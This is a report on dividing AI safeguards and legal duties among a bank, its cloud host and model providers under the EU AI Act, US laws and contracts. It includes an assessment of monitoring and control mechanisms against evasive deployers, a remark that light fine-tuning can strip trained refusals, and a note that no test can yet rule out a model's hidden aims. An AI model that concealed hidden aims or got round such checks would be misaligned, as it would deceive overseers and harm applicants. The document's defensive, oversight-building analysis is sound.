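A rule requiring a specific control is hard to write when every company builds that control differently. Ansari compares output filters at four companies. AWS sells a filter that customers configure, while Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that customers have to call separately, and Google lets customers set one of five thresholds for each of four types of harm. If a law required providers to "offer output filtering", all four would probably comply, even if an OpenAI customer never called the moderation service.

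### The EU AI Act's division of duties

The AI Act distinguishes a model, such as Claude, from a system built with it, such as the lending agent. The company that develops either one is a provider, so the bank can be a "system provider" without having trained a model. If the invented bank lent in the EU, it would be both system provider and deployer, because the Act's definition of a provider includes companies that develop a system for their own use. Annex III of the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. The Act exempts some systems that only do preparatory work, but not those that profile people, so the bank probably couldn't claim the exemption on the grounds that its agent only drafts decisions.

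**Duties of the model provider.** Article 53 requires model providers to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give a shorter set to companies that build systems on their models. Annex XII lists the minimum contents of that shorter set, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, the maximum size of its inputs, and the type and origin of its training data. An official can easily check whether each item is included. The list doesn't include how often the model misreads payslips. Article 53 also requires the documentation to give system builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, but a provider and a bank may disagree about what information that requires.

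Article 55 adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Providers must test these models, including with simulated attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself, either to judge compliance when documents aren't enough or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can demand access through the programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools", including source code, and can appoint independent experts. This is the Act's strongest check on the provider's layer, because the Commission can run tests that the provider didn't choose.

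**Agreements between companies.** Under Article 25, a business becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on one, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system for a high-risk use. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) expanded the help such a business can expect from the original provider, which must supply technical documentation, describe known failures and give targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A bank that ignored such a statement and used a general chat product to assess loans would take on the provider's duties without any right to this help.

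Article 25(4) covers the bank's own agent because the bank built it from a rented model. The bank and its supplier must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the bank needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the supplies listed in Article 25(4) and made breaches punishable by fines. It contains no similar opt-out for a commercial model provider. An authority can check within minutes that an agreement exists, but it would need technical expertise to judge whether the agreed access is enough to detect a biased model. An arrangement like Bedrock's adds a further difficulty because the bank's contract is with the cloud company, and the model's developer may have no contract with the bank.

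**Duties of the deployer.** Article 26 requires deployers to follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and monitor how it works. They must also keep its automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The bank controls its gateway's log but not the provider's classifier scores or the unencrypted reasoning. A deployer could reduce this duty by choosing a service that leaves more of the logs with the provider. Article 12 limits that tactic by requiring system providers to make their systems technically able to record events automatically.

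The EU AI Act amendments took effect on July 27, 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that they postponed the high-risk rules but not the duties on general-purpose models.

| Duty | Main party | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation and systemic-risk duties (Articles 53 and 55) | Model provider | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
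| Commission evaluations of models (Article 92) | Model provider | August 2, 2026 |
| New bans on AI systems that make sexual images without consent or child sexual abuse material | System provider and deployer | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses such as lending, including Articles 25 and 26 | System provider, its suppliers and deployer | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | System provider, its suppliers and deployer | August 2, 2028 |

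Model providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line.

The delay was partly because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were missing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards, on quality management. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models. The Commission points companies to a voluntary Code of Practice, but following the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only bought time.

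The delay could help the bank well beyond December 2, 2027. A system already in use before that date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterward. The amendment leaves unclear whether a new version of the rented model would count as such a change. If it doesn't, a lending agent launched in 2026 could remain exempt from these duties for years, even if the model behind it changed several times.

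**Fine-tuning can make the bank a model provider.** Under the indicative test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computation trained the original, and the original poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

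A bank would rarely come close. Suppose it fine-tuned a model with 100 billion weights on 10,000 old loan files of 10,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in total. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token:

$$6 \times 10^{11} \times 10^{8} = 6 \times 10^{19}$$

This is about 1/55,000 of the limit. The test is easy to apply, but it doesn't measure safety, since a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals. The Act wouldn't treat the bank as having made a new model, but the bank would still be responsible for the lending system.

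The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models and many systems that companies build on their own models, such as a provider's chat app. It can inspect such a company's premises, order it to explain the system and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. The national financial supervisor oversees the bank's lending agent. If that supervisor can't get the information it needs about the underlying model, Article 75 lets it ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever the Office considers relevant within 30 days. A complaint about one refused loan could therefore lead regulators to question the model provider, which the bank has no power to do itself.

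The new ban on sexual images shows how a law can divide responsibility for an outcome. A system provider breaks the ban by offering a system that is intended to produce such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces them and lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose. The European Union lists refusal training, prompt guardrails, classifiers, usage restrictions and abuse detection as possible safeguards, so a company can combine several layers. Officials can test the result directly by trying to reproduce the prohibited output.

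### US state laws and federal bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours. The Act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. All three laws regulate the developer, so a bank that rents a model has no duties under them.

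OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy both California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, shows what a disclosure duty produces. It sorts model abilities into three tiers for cyberattacks, biological, chemical and nuclear threats, and loss of control, and calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. An official could check some of its commitments from dated documents. For example, OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether to update the risk reports on its most capable models, and to publish a record of material changes to the framework within 30 days. Other commitments are too vague to check, such as that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts and will apply "appropriate" safety measures.

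California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework. This makes the framework binding, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise little. The bank would also learn almost nothing about loans from the framework, because it covers severe harms such as incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model that treated one neighbourhood unfairly could do a lot of harm without coming near those figures.

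In Congress, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law as of December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government evaluate models and block dangerous ones. They differ in what they would demand beyond that:

| Bill | Main additional demand |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | No binding federal safety standards |
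| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability when a model's unintended actions harm third parties |

None of the proposals would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in giving officials evidence not selected by the developer, but most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months.

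Liability can make self-reporting less reliable, because a company that reports an incident may be supplying evidence for a lawsuit. Ansari cites a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to borrow from aviation, where safety reports are kept separate from liability and an independent body investigates accidents. A government that adopted both the SAFE AI Act's liability rules and the states' reporting duties would have to decide how far a developer's report could be used against it in court.

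### Banks and models they can't inspect

Financial supervisors mostly regulate the bank and expect it to manage its suppliers. For years, the main US guidance on models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued in 2011. It told banks to validate models they bought, even if the seller kept the code secret. A bank that couldn't examine a model's workings was to rely more on testing how its results changed with different inputs.

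On April 17, 2026, US bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2. According to XSOC Corp's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI from its formal scope. Banks must still govern these systems appropriately, and the guidance keeps principles such as continuous monitoring and "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people able to question a model. XSOC, which was responding to a consultation, sells security software for AI and so has an interest in describing a gap.

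The exclusion could apply to only part of the bank's lending process. If a language model extracted an applicant's income and a traditional credit score decided the loan, the guidance would cover the score but not the language model. An error in the income figure would still affect the decision, so an examiner would need to test both together.

EU rules reach further into the supply chain. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, keeps banks fully responsible for services they buy from technology suppliers. It also lets European authorities oversee and inspect suppliers that are critical to the financial system. The 19 critical suppliers they named in November 2025 included AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The authorities could therefore inspect a cloud company that ran a bank's rented model more easily than the company that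 trained it. In the US, the Bank Service Company Act lets banking agencies examine services that outside companies perform for a bank. The agencies can probably also examine a cloud host more easily than a developer with no role in running the service.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, consulted in 2026 on sound practices for AI, including model selection, explainability, human oversight and suppliers. The FSB can't impose these practices, but national supervisors often draw on its work. According to XSOC Corp, the draft acknowledges that people can't monitor AI agents in real time and suggests that another agent may have to help.

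XSOC objects that the draft relies on governance and documentation where technical controls exist. It recommends logs that reveal later changes, with copies of their latest code regularly lodged with an outside timestamping service. By its figures, one processor core can sign 72,000 records a second, so signing the invented bank's 40,000 monthly requests would take less than a second. Processing time is therefore a poor reason not to require such logs. But XSOC is wrong that Article 12 of the AI Act already requires them, because the article requires automatic recording but not protection against tampering.

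It also proposes that banks record whether each safeguard they rely on is in the model's weights, where retraining can remove it, or outside them. This would take little work to document and would make it obvious to an examiner what to ask next.

US law makes a lender responsible for explaining why it refused credit, whoever built the model. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, the lender has to give a refused applicant the specific main reasons or explain how to request them. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and saying that the applicant failed its internal standards isn't enough. In the EU, new consumer credit rules were due to apply from November 20, 2026. They let applicants ask for an explanation and a human review when a lender uses automated processing.

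A model's explanation can include a reason that didn't drive its decision, so a fluent explanation doesn't satisfy the accuracy requirement. An examiner can test the stated reason without access to the weights. Suppose the stated reason for a refusal is debts of 48% of income, above the bank's limit of 40%. The examiner lowers the debts to 35%, changes nothing else and runs the file 20 times. If the agent still refuses 18 times, something other than debt was enough to cause a refusal. If the agent switches to approval, debt mattered in this file, but other factors may have too. If the notice gave two reasons, the examiner should change both.

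### What a regulator could mandate today

Ansari examined twenty control mechanisms to determine which of them a regulator could require with existing technology. He used public documentation from the same four companies, although he examined AWS's only briefly. He rated each mechanism from 1 (a major company already runs the underlying technology) to 4 (it exists only as an academic idea). If the evidence was uncertain, he chose the more cautious rating.

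Fifteen mechanisms received a 1. Ansari considers seven of them central to national regulation: usage records for each request, customer identification, access licences, output filters, limits on processing location, rate limits and the power to suspend a deployment. The provider or host already runs all seven in some form, so a law could require them without new technology.

A rating of 1 doesn't mean that the control would work against someone trying to evade it. Ansari therefore also judged each mechanism against adversaries in four roles, such as user and deployer, and at three levels of capability. The table gives the number of mechanisms out of twenty that he rated adequate:

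| Adversary's capability | Against a user | Against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

Against a state-level deployer, he rated 17 mechanisms inadequate and three partly effective. A state can run a model on its own machines, beyond the reach of a commercial host's records and filters. A bank has fewer resources, but its supervisor should still worry about the middle row, which covers a moderately capable deployer that lies. He rated only attestation and the signing of reasoning and tool calls adequate against that deployer. No major model service lets customers verify an attestation yet, and only the provider can check the signatures. A supervisor that suspected a bank of hiding requests would have to get records from the host as well as the bank.

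Agreement between the second rater's scores and Ansari's for seven mechanisms was 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect and near misses get partial credit. Without partial credit, agreement was 0.53, and seven mechanisms are too few for a firm estimate of either figure. At least one factual premise is also doubtful, since Ansari describes Anthropic as offering raw reasoning traces, but according to Anthropic's documentation it offers only summaries. The broad pattern seems more reliable than any single rating because it rests on the fact that most of these controls work only if the company running them cooperates.

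### Who should carry the duties

Duties on providers have the advantage of scale, because a provider that corrects a flaw in training or improves a classifier protects every customer at once. Only the provider can inspect or change the weights. There are also few frontier developers, so a small expert agency could examine them all.

A provider doesn't know whether its model is assessing a loan or writing a novel. Laws that cover only providers whose training computation exceeds a threshold can also miss dangerous models. Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, identify four ways to build a highly capable model while staying below such a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model and using more computation when the model answers. Supporters of thresholds reply that they are a practical first filter, as long as regulators also test models and monitor them after release.

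Hosts appeal to regulators because every request to a rented model passes through their servers. Egan and Heim argue that cloud companies should have to identify customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks identify account holders. Heim and colleagues would give computing providers a broader role in keeping records, verifying claims and enforcing rules. The case for regulating hosts is especially strong in finance, where the three largest cloud companies serve most of the industry.

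Critics point out that checking a few huge training projects is much easier than checking millions of small requests, and that reading those requests looks more like surveillance of communications than financial reporting. People can also download a model and run it elsewhere. Alexander argues that efficient open-weight models make this kind of chokepoint partly obsolete. That objection is strong for hostile users but weaker for banks, which mostly rent their models and need a legitimate supplier. But the AI Act has no separate category for hosts, so in European finance much of their regulation comes from the rules on technology suppliers.

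The best argument for regulating downstream firms is that they know what the system is for. When a bank uses another company's model, for example, only the bank can stop a payout, correct a refusal or tell an applicant what happened. A court can also hold the bank to account without determining how the model works.

There are thousands of such firms, though, and many couldn't fix a flaw in the model even if they found it. Raposo thinks the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems. In Ansari's summary, Williams and colleagues take a middle position, that governments should start with voluntary guidance and duties on upstream developers before regulating downstream developers directly. That sequence comes too late for lending, because banks are already accountable for discrimination and for the reasons behind their decisions. Giving banks enough information from upstream developers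 to meet those duties would be more useful.

Regulators can sensibly assign each duty to the party that can change the result, and require the others to keep records that could show whether that party's account is false. If a model produced biased drafts for every bank, the provider would have to fix the model, and each bank would have to stop relying on the drafts. The host couldn't judge the bias, but its records could confirm how many applications each bank had sent.

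### What an authority can check now

Duties on the bank's gateway are the easiest to check. A supervisor could read the payout rule and send 300 forbidden requests to a test system. If the gateway refused them all, the true failure rate for such requests would probably be below 1%. The supervisor would also have to confirm that the live system used the same rule and that no payments bypassed it.

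| Demand | What an authority can do now | What it would still have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The bank blocks unauthorised payouts | Read the rule and send test calls | Very little, if it also checks other routes to the payment system |
| The bank keeps complete logs | Compare them with the host's bill and sample some files | Use of personal accounts and hidden AI features |
| The bank gives true reasons for refusals | Change the facts in a file and rerun it | Influences that the test didn't vary |
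| The provider or host blocks dangerous requests | Send known attacks from an ordinary account | Performance against new attacks |
| The provider reports incidents on time | Compare the dates of the discovery and the report | Incidents that nobody noticed or disclosed |
| The host doesn't store text | Inspect its servers and procedures | Copies that the inspectors didn't find |
| The host runs the named model | Run statistical tests | Small changes, until the service offers attestation |
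| The provider has ruled out dangerous hidden aims | Review its evidence and run its own tests | Most of the claim, because no settled test exists |

For the last three rows, a law that required only a written assurance would produce little more than paperwork. An inspection would improve the evidence on storage. Even full access wouldn't be enough to rule out hidden aims, so requiring the provider to state what it tested and what it couldn't rule out would be better than demanding a certificate that the model is safe.

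Attestation is the requirement most likely to progress from written assurances to technical proof, because the hardware already exists. Regulators could now require hosts to offer it, starting with high-risk uses such as lending, and require model providers to register each version's fingerprint with an auditor.

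## Dividing the controls for one bank's lending agent

Supervisors will hold the bank responsible for its lending agent whatever its suppliers do, so the bank has to decide which safeguards to run itself and which to leave to the cloud company or the model provider. It can work through one harm at a time:

1. Describe the harm as an event that someone could notice, such as "the agent refuses an applicant because of her neighbourhood". "Bias" is too vague to assign to anyone.
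2. List which party could observe the event, which could prevent it, and which could prove afterwards what happened.
3. Choose a control, preferably one the bank can run itself, and name the employee responsible for it.
4. Decide what evidence to keep, including at least one record that the bank couldn't have altered alone.
5. Write down what could still go wrong, and have a named manager accept that risk.

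For the unfair refusal, the second step rules out most parties. The bank's suppliers can't judge whether a refusal was justified, and the bank can't reliably prevent an unfair one. The bank therefore has to find and reverse unfair refusals, using the paired applications described earlier and blind decisions, which officers make before seeing the agent's draft. An outside auditor could repeat the paired test so that the bank doesn't rely only on its own result.

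The same steps for all five harms give this division:

| Harm | Who can observe it | Who can prevent it | What could prove it | Control | Evidence to keep | Risk left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair or unexplained refusal | Bank, through tests | Bank, in part | An auditor's repeat of the tests | Blind decisions by officers, paired applications, tests of the stated reasons | Loan file, draft, officer's decision, test results | Influences that no test varied, and biases the officers share |
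| Leak of applicant data | Bank at its gateway, host on its servers | Bank, before the data leaves | The recipient's records | Tool limits, zero data retention, a filter that compares names and account numbers with the loan file | Prompts, answers, tool calls, storage access logs | Copies on the host's servers |
| Unannounced model change | Provider and host directly, bank through tests | Provider or host | Attestation, once the service offers it | Monthly run of 1,100 fixed loan files | Saved answers, model names, suppliers' notices | Small changes, such as 8-bit compression |
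| Misuse through stolen credentials | Host, and bank from its bill | Bank | The host's request records | Credentials that expire quickly and work only from the gateway's network | Hourly counts from both sides, the host's alerts | A thief who gets into the gateway |
| Loss of access | Bank, at once | Nobody at the bank | The supplier's notice | Tested fallback model at another company | Notices, error logs, drill times | An event that removes both models |

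### Alerts, reviewer hours and retests

Suppose a loan officer signs every decision, and each one takes five minutes with the agent's draft. At 950 applications a working day, that is about 79 hours of work a day, or ten officers' full time. The estimate below excludes this time because it is ordinary lending work, and covers only the additional checks.

| Check | Assumptions | Hours a month | Extra model runs |
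|---|---|---|---|
| Blind decisions | 50 each working day, 10 minutes each | 175 | 0 |
| Paired applications | 1,600 pairs, one day to study the results | 8 | 3,200 |
| Stated reasons | 100 refusals, 20 reruns each, 5 minutes to prepare a file | 8 | 2,000 |
| Data-leak alarms | 80,000 checks, 1% flagged, 2 minutes each | 27 | 0 |
| Version test | 1,100 files each for the main and fallback models, half a day | 4 | 2,200 |
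| Misuse alerts | 1 request in 1,000 flagged, 30 minutes each | 20 | 0 |
| Drill | Once a quarter, six people for three hours | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | 248 | 7,400 |

The bank would need nearly two more full-time employees, if each works about 140 hours a month. At 20 cents a run, the retests would cost $1,480, while the agent's 40,000 ordinary requests would cost at most $8,000. Staff time is by far the larger expense, so the bank has little reason to save on test runs.

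The alarm rates are the least certain of these numbers. If the data-leak filter flagged 5% of checks instead of 1%, it would raise 4,000 alarms, and reviewing them would take 133 hours. The bank should measure the rate on its own files before it hires anyone.

The blind decisions also include few cases from small groups. If 5% of applicants live in a neighbourhood the bank is worried about, officers will decide only about 52 of those cases a month. They would need a year to collect 630, so the bank has to rely on the paired applications to detect any sudden change.

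An automatic hourly comparison of requests at the host and the gateway can reveal the use of stolen credentials that a monthly comparison might miss. Suppose a thief sends 500 requests on a Sunday, when the lending agent doesn't work. They add 1.25% to the month's total, which the bank might put down to retries. The hourly comparison would show requests at the host and none at the gateway.

Loss of access is the one harm that staff can't handle themselves. Without the agent, an officer has to order the credit report and read the payslips, which might take 30 minutes per application. The ten officers could then handle 160 applications a day, and the backlog would grow by 790 a day, reaching nearly 4,000 after a week.

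The right fallback depends on why the bank loses access to the model. If the provider retires one model, another model on the same cloud is enough. But if the cloud company suspends the bank's account, the bank needs a second account at a different company. The bank has to arrange the contract, retention settings and credentials for that account beforehand.

### Contract terms

The bank's contract is with the cloud company, so the bank has to get the terms it needs in that contract or sign a separate agreement with the model provider. Negotiated contracts are usually confidential, but published terms show what every customer gets, and governments' template clauses show what large buyers ask for.

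Customers get little protection against model changes by default. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement requires OpenAI to give notice only if an update "materially reduces" the service's functionality. The customer then has five business days to choose to leave, with 30 days' written notice. An update that made the agent refuse more applicants from one neighbourhood might not reduce functionality. If OpenAI weakens its security measures, the five days run from the update, so a bank that finds out a week later has lost the right to leave under this clause.

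Some models come in fixed versions. A list in OpenAI's data documentation includes dated "snapshots" such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, but it shows gpt-6-astra without a date. The bank should ask which name refers to a model that won't change, and how long OpenAI will offer that model.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, has gone further. Its new clause combines notice of a model change with access to the successor and tests that the buyer runs. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends that private buyers copy this structure, but cautions that they don't have GSA's bargaining power.

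Even GSA had to compromise on its AI contract clause. Industry strongly opposed the first version, from March 2026. A June revision added an exception for trade secrets and capped the supplier's liability for decommissioning costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). In August, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir still objected to parts of it, including a possible exclusion of open-source AI. GSA then issued the clause as a deviation from its normal rules so that agencies could use it before formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the final text included changes some industry groups had requested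 and took effect on October 19.

The bank can calculate how long an evaluation window it needs. The new model could draft decisions in parallel with the old one, while officers check 50 of its drafts each working day. In 30 days they would check about 1,050. Even if they found no serious errors, the model could still make as many as 57 a month. In 90 days they would check about 3,150, and finding no serious errors would lower that limit to 19.

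Standard terms require notice of some incidents. An archived version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) requires each side to tell the other "promptly" about a breach of its confidential information, which includes the customer's prompts and answers. The terms set no deadline in hours and don't require either side to report a safeguard that failed without a data breach, such as a classifier that stopped working. Customers must also report a compromised account, and OpenAI holds them responsible for all activity under their accounts.

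For logs, the bank could borrow from the EU's model clauses for public buyers of AI. They require automatic logging and record-keeping, according to IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*. JD Supra's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* notes that private companies can adopt them one clause at a time. The European Commission's (2025) version for high-risk systems defines the AI system to include "any new versions thereof". The bank should copy that phrase so that a supplier can't argue its promises covered only the original model.

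Retention terms vary with the customer's size and the model. Under Google Cloud's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, customers can use features that Google designates "Advanced AI" only if they consent to storage for up to 60 days and possible human review, regardless of their earlier choices. Google promises 30 days' notice before it adds a generally available feature to this group. A bank that can't accept the storage would have those 30 days to move its agent.

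A change of subcontractor can force a similar choice. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* gives customers 30 days to object to a new company that would process their data. If the two sides can't agree on an alternative, either can end the affected service, and OpenAI refunds prepaid fees.

Exit terms mostly protect the supplier. The 2024 version of Anthropic's terms let it end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. The current version dates from June 2025, according to *Anthropic Commercial Terms* from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. That version's suspension clause, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, allows suspension even when the customer has done nothing wrong, such as when Anthropic's costs rise materially or it loses one of its own suppliers. Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's resulting losses.

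A customer that leaves OpenAI immediately owes any unpaid minimum commitment, unless it terminates "for cause". The agreement doesn't state whether a harmful update counts as cause, so the bank should have a term added confirming that it does.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on November 13, can also override a clause the bank has negotiated, because they take priority over the customer's agreement if the two conflict. They also make customers responsible for supervising OpenAI's own agents and for those agents' actions. The bank should ask for a sentence that gives its negotiated terms priority over any terms posted online.

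| Clause to ask for | Availability | What it would not show the bank |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version, notice of every change, and 90 days with both the old and new models | Fixed versions are standard for some models; the rest needs negotiation | Whether the named version is really running |
| Breach notice within 24 hours, and notice of failed safeguards | Prompt breach notice is standard at Anthropic; the rest needs negotiation | Incidents the supplier missed |
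| Monthly export of request identifiers, model names and filter outcomes | Responses contain some of this; providers refuse to supply readable reasoning | Why the model gave an answer |
| No storage, or storage under the bank's keys, with alerts sent to a staffed address | Eligible customers can get it; Google refuses for "Advanced AI" | Copies made during processing |
| Yearly audit report, and permission for outside testers | OpenAI supplies a security report once a year; testing needs negotiation | Hidden aims or unfair treatment in the model |
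| 90 days' notice of termination, and deletion of data | OpenAI deletes within 30 days; Anthropic refuses compensation for suspension | Whether every copy is gone |

These clauses give the bank a claim against a supplier after something goes wrong. They don't let the bank inspect the system, and the claim may be small. OpenAI's agreement caps most liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the bank paid $8,000 a month, the cap would be $96,000. If a year's 240,000 applications leaked, the bank could then recover at most 40 cents per application, unless an exception such as gross negligence applied. A higher cap is worth negotiating, but the bank would protect its applicants more by sending the supplier less of their data.

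### Running an open-weight model instead

The bank could avoid many of these negotiations by downloading a model and running it on machines it controls. It would then own the servers, the filters and a copy of the weights, which changes the position for each harm:

| Harm | What the bank would gain | What the bank would take on |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair refusal | Full reasoning traces, activations, and the ability to retrain the model | New tests after every change |
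| Data leak | No outside company has to receive the prompts | Security of the model servers and their logs |
| Unannounced change | Weights with a fingerprint it can check | Updates to the serving software, which can also change answers |
| Stolen credentials | A model that only its own network can reach | All monitoring for misuse |
| Loss of access | A copy that the provider can't switch off | Spare machines and repairs |

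If the model misread payslips from one employer, the bank could fine-tune it on corrected examples instead of waiting for the provider to fix it. The bank could also use concept erasure to test whether an applicant's neighbourhood affects the drafts. Both jobs need specialists, and many banks don't employ them.

The bank would lose the provider's view of attacks on other customers. It would get no warning of a new kind of attack, even if criminals had already tried it elsewhere, and would have to fix the weakness itself.

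The best open-weight models are now months behind closed models in capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, measures an average lag of four months since January 2026.

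These figures may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks in May 2026 and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private results are probably a better guide to unfamiliar work.

A lag of a few months matters less if the older model was already good enough. Ergo now scores about as well as Claude Fable 5 did in June. If Fable 5 drafted loan decisions well, Ergo might too, but neither score measures how well a model reads payslips. The bank can check how well each model does this work by running its 1,100 test files and the paired applications on both models.

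Cost is a stronger objection for a lender of this size. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). At 8 bits each, they fill 3 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 38 chips, which takes five servers of eight chips each. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, running all 40 around the clock costs about $86,000 a month. Renting them only during working hours would cut this to about $20,000, but the bank would need to be sure of getting them back each morning.

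By contrast, Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At those prices, a request as long as the one in the bank's sample log costs about 4 cents, so 40,000 of them cost about $1,600. The hosted service is cheaper because many customers share its machines. To run its own servers, the bank would also need perhaps three engineers who could cover for each other. A smaller open-weight model would reduce the hardware bill but not the number of engineers.

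For this bank, an open-weight model makes more sense as the fallback. The bank could keep renting its closed model and have a second cloud company host the open one. If that company also failed, the bank could move the same weights to a third. To check the host properly, the bank could rent 40 chips for one day, at about $2,900, and generate reference answers, which it can't do with a closed model. The second company would still process the prompts, and the bank still couldn't read the activations. A larger bank with several agents might reasonably choose to run the open model itself, because it could spread the fixed cost over far more requests.

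### Signs that the division has failed

A division of controls can look complete on paper and still leave work undone, and reviewing alerts is an obvious weak point. Under standard terms for Fable 5 on Bedrock, AWS may review flagged traffic, while under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards the alerts go to the bank. If the bank's cloud team switched arrangements without telling the security team, the security team and AWS would each assume the other was reviewing the traffic, and the alerts would sit unread in a storage folder.

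The bank can look for this and similar failures in its own records:

- An alert is more than one working day old and has no employee's name on it.
- The model name in the log changed, but nobody ran the version test.
- The host's request count has exceeded the gateway's for two months, and nobody has explained why.
- Officers have signed a month of drafts without changing any.
- The lending and security teams name different people when asked who can stop the agent.

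A drill would reveal more than these records, because it tests whether people act. The bank should agree on it with the cloud company first and tell as few of its own staff as possible. It might go like this:

1. On a Sunday evening, a tester uses a special credential to call the model from outside the gateway. The tester sends 200 harmless requests that the cloud company has agreed to treat as suspicious.
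2. The cloud company records when it sent the alert and to which address. The bank records when the hourly comparison found the extra requests, when an employee opened the alert, and when someone withdrew the credential.
3. On Monday morning, the bank blocks its main model at the gateway, as if the provider had suspended the account. The lending team has to switch to the fallback.
4. An employee who took no part in the drill tries to reconstruct both events from the logs.

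The bank should set time limits before the drill, such as one hour to withdraw the credential and two hours to switch models. About 240 applications would wait during a two-hour switch, and ten officers could clear them over the following days with some overtime. If the cloud company sent the alert at 8:05 p.m. on Sunday and nobody at the bank opened it until Tuesday, the bank should make one person responsible for these alerts, name a deputy, and repeat the drill within a month.

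If a cloud company refuses to send a test alert, the bank can place a dummy alert in its own storage and send a message to the account's email address. This would show whether the bank's employees respond, but not whether the cloud company would notice misuse.
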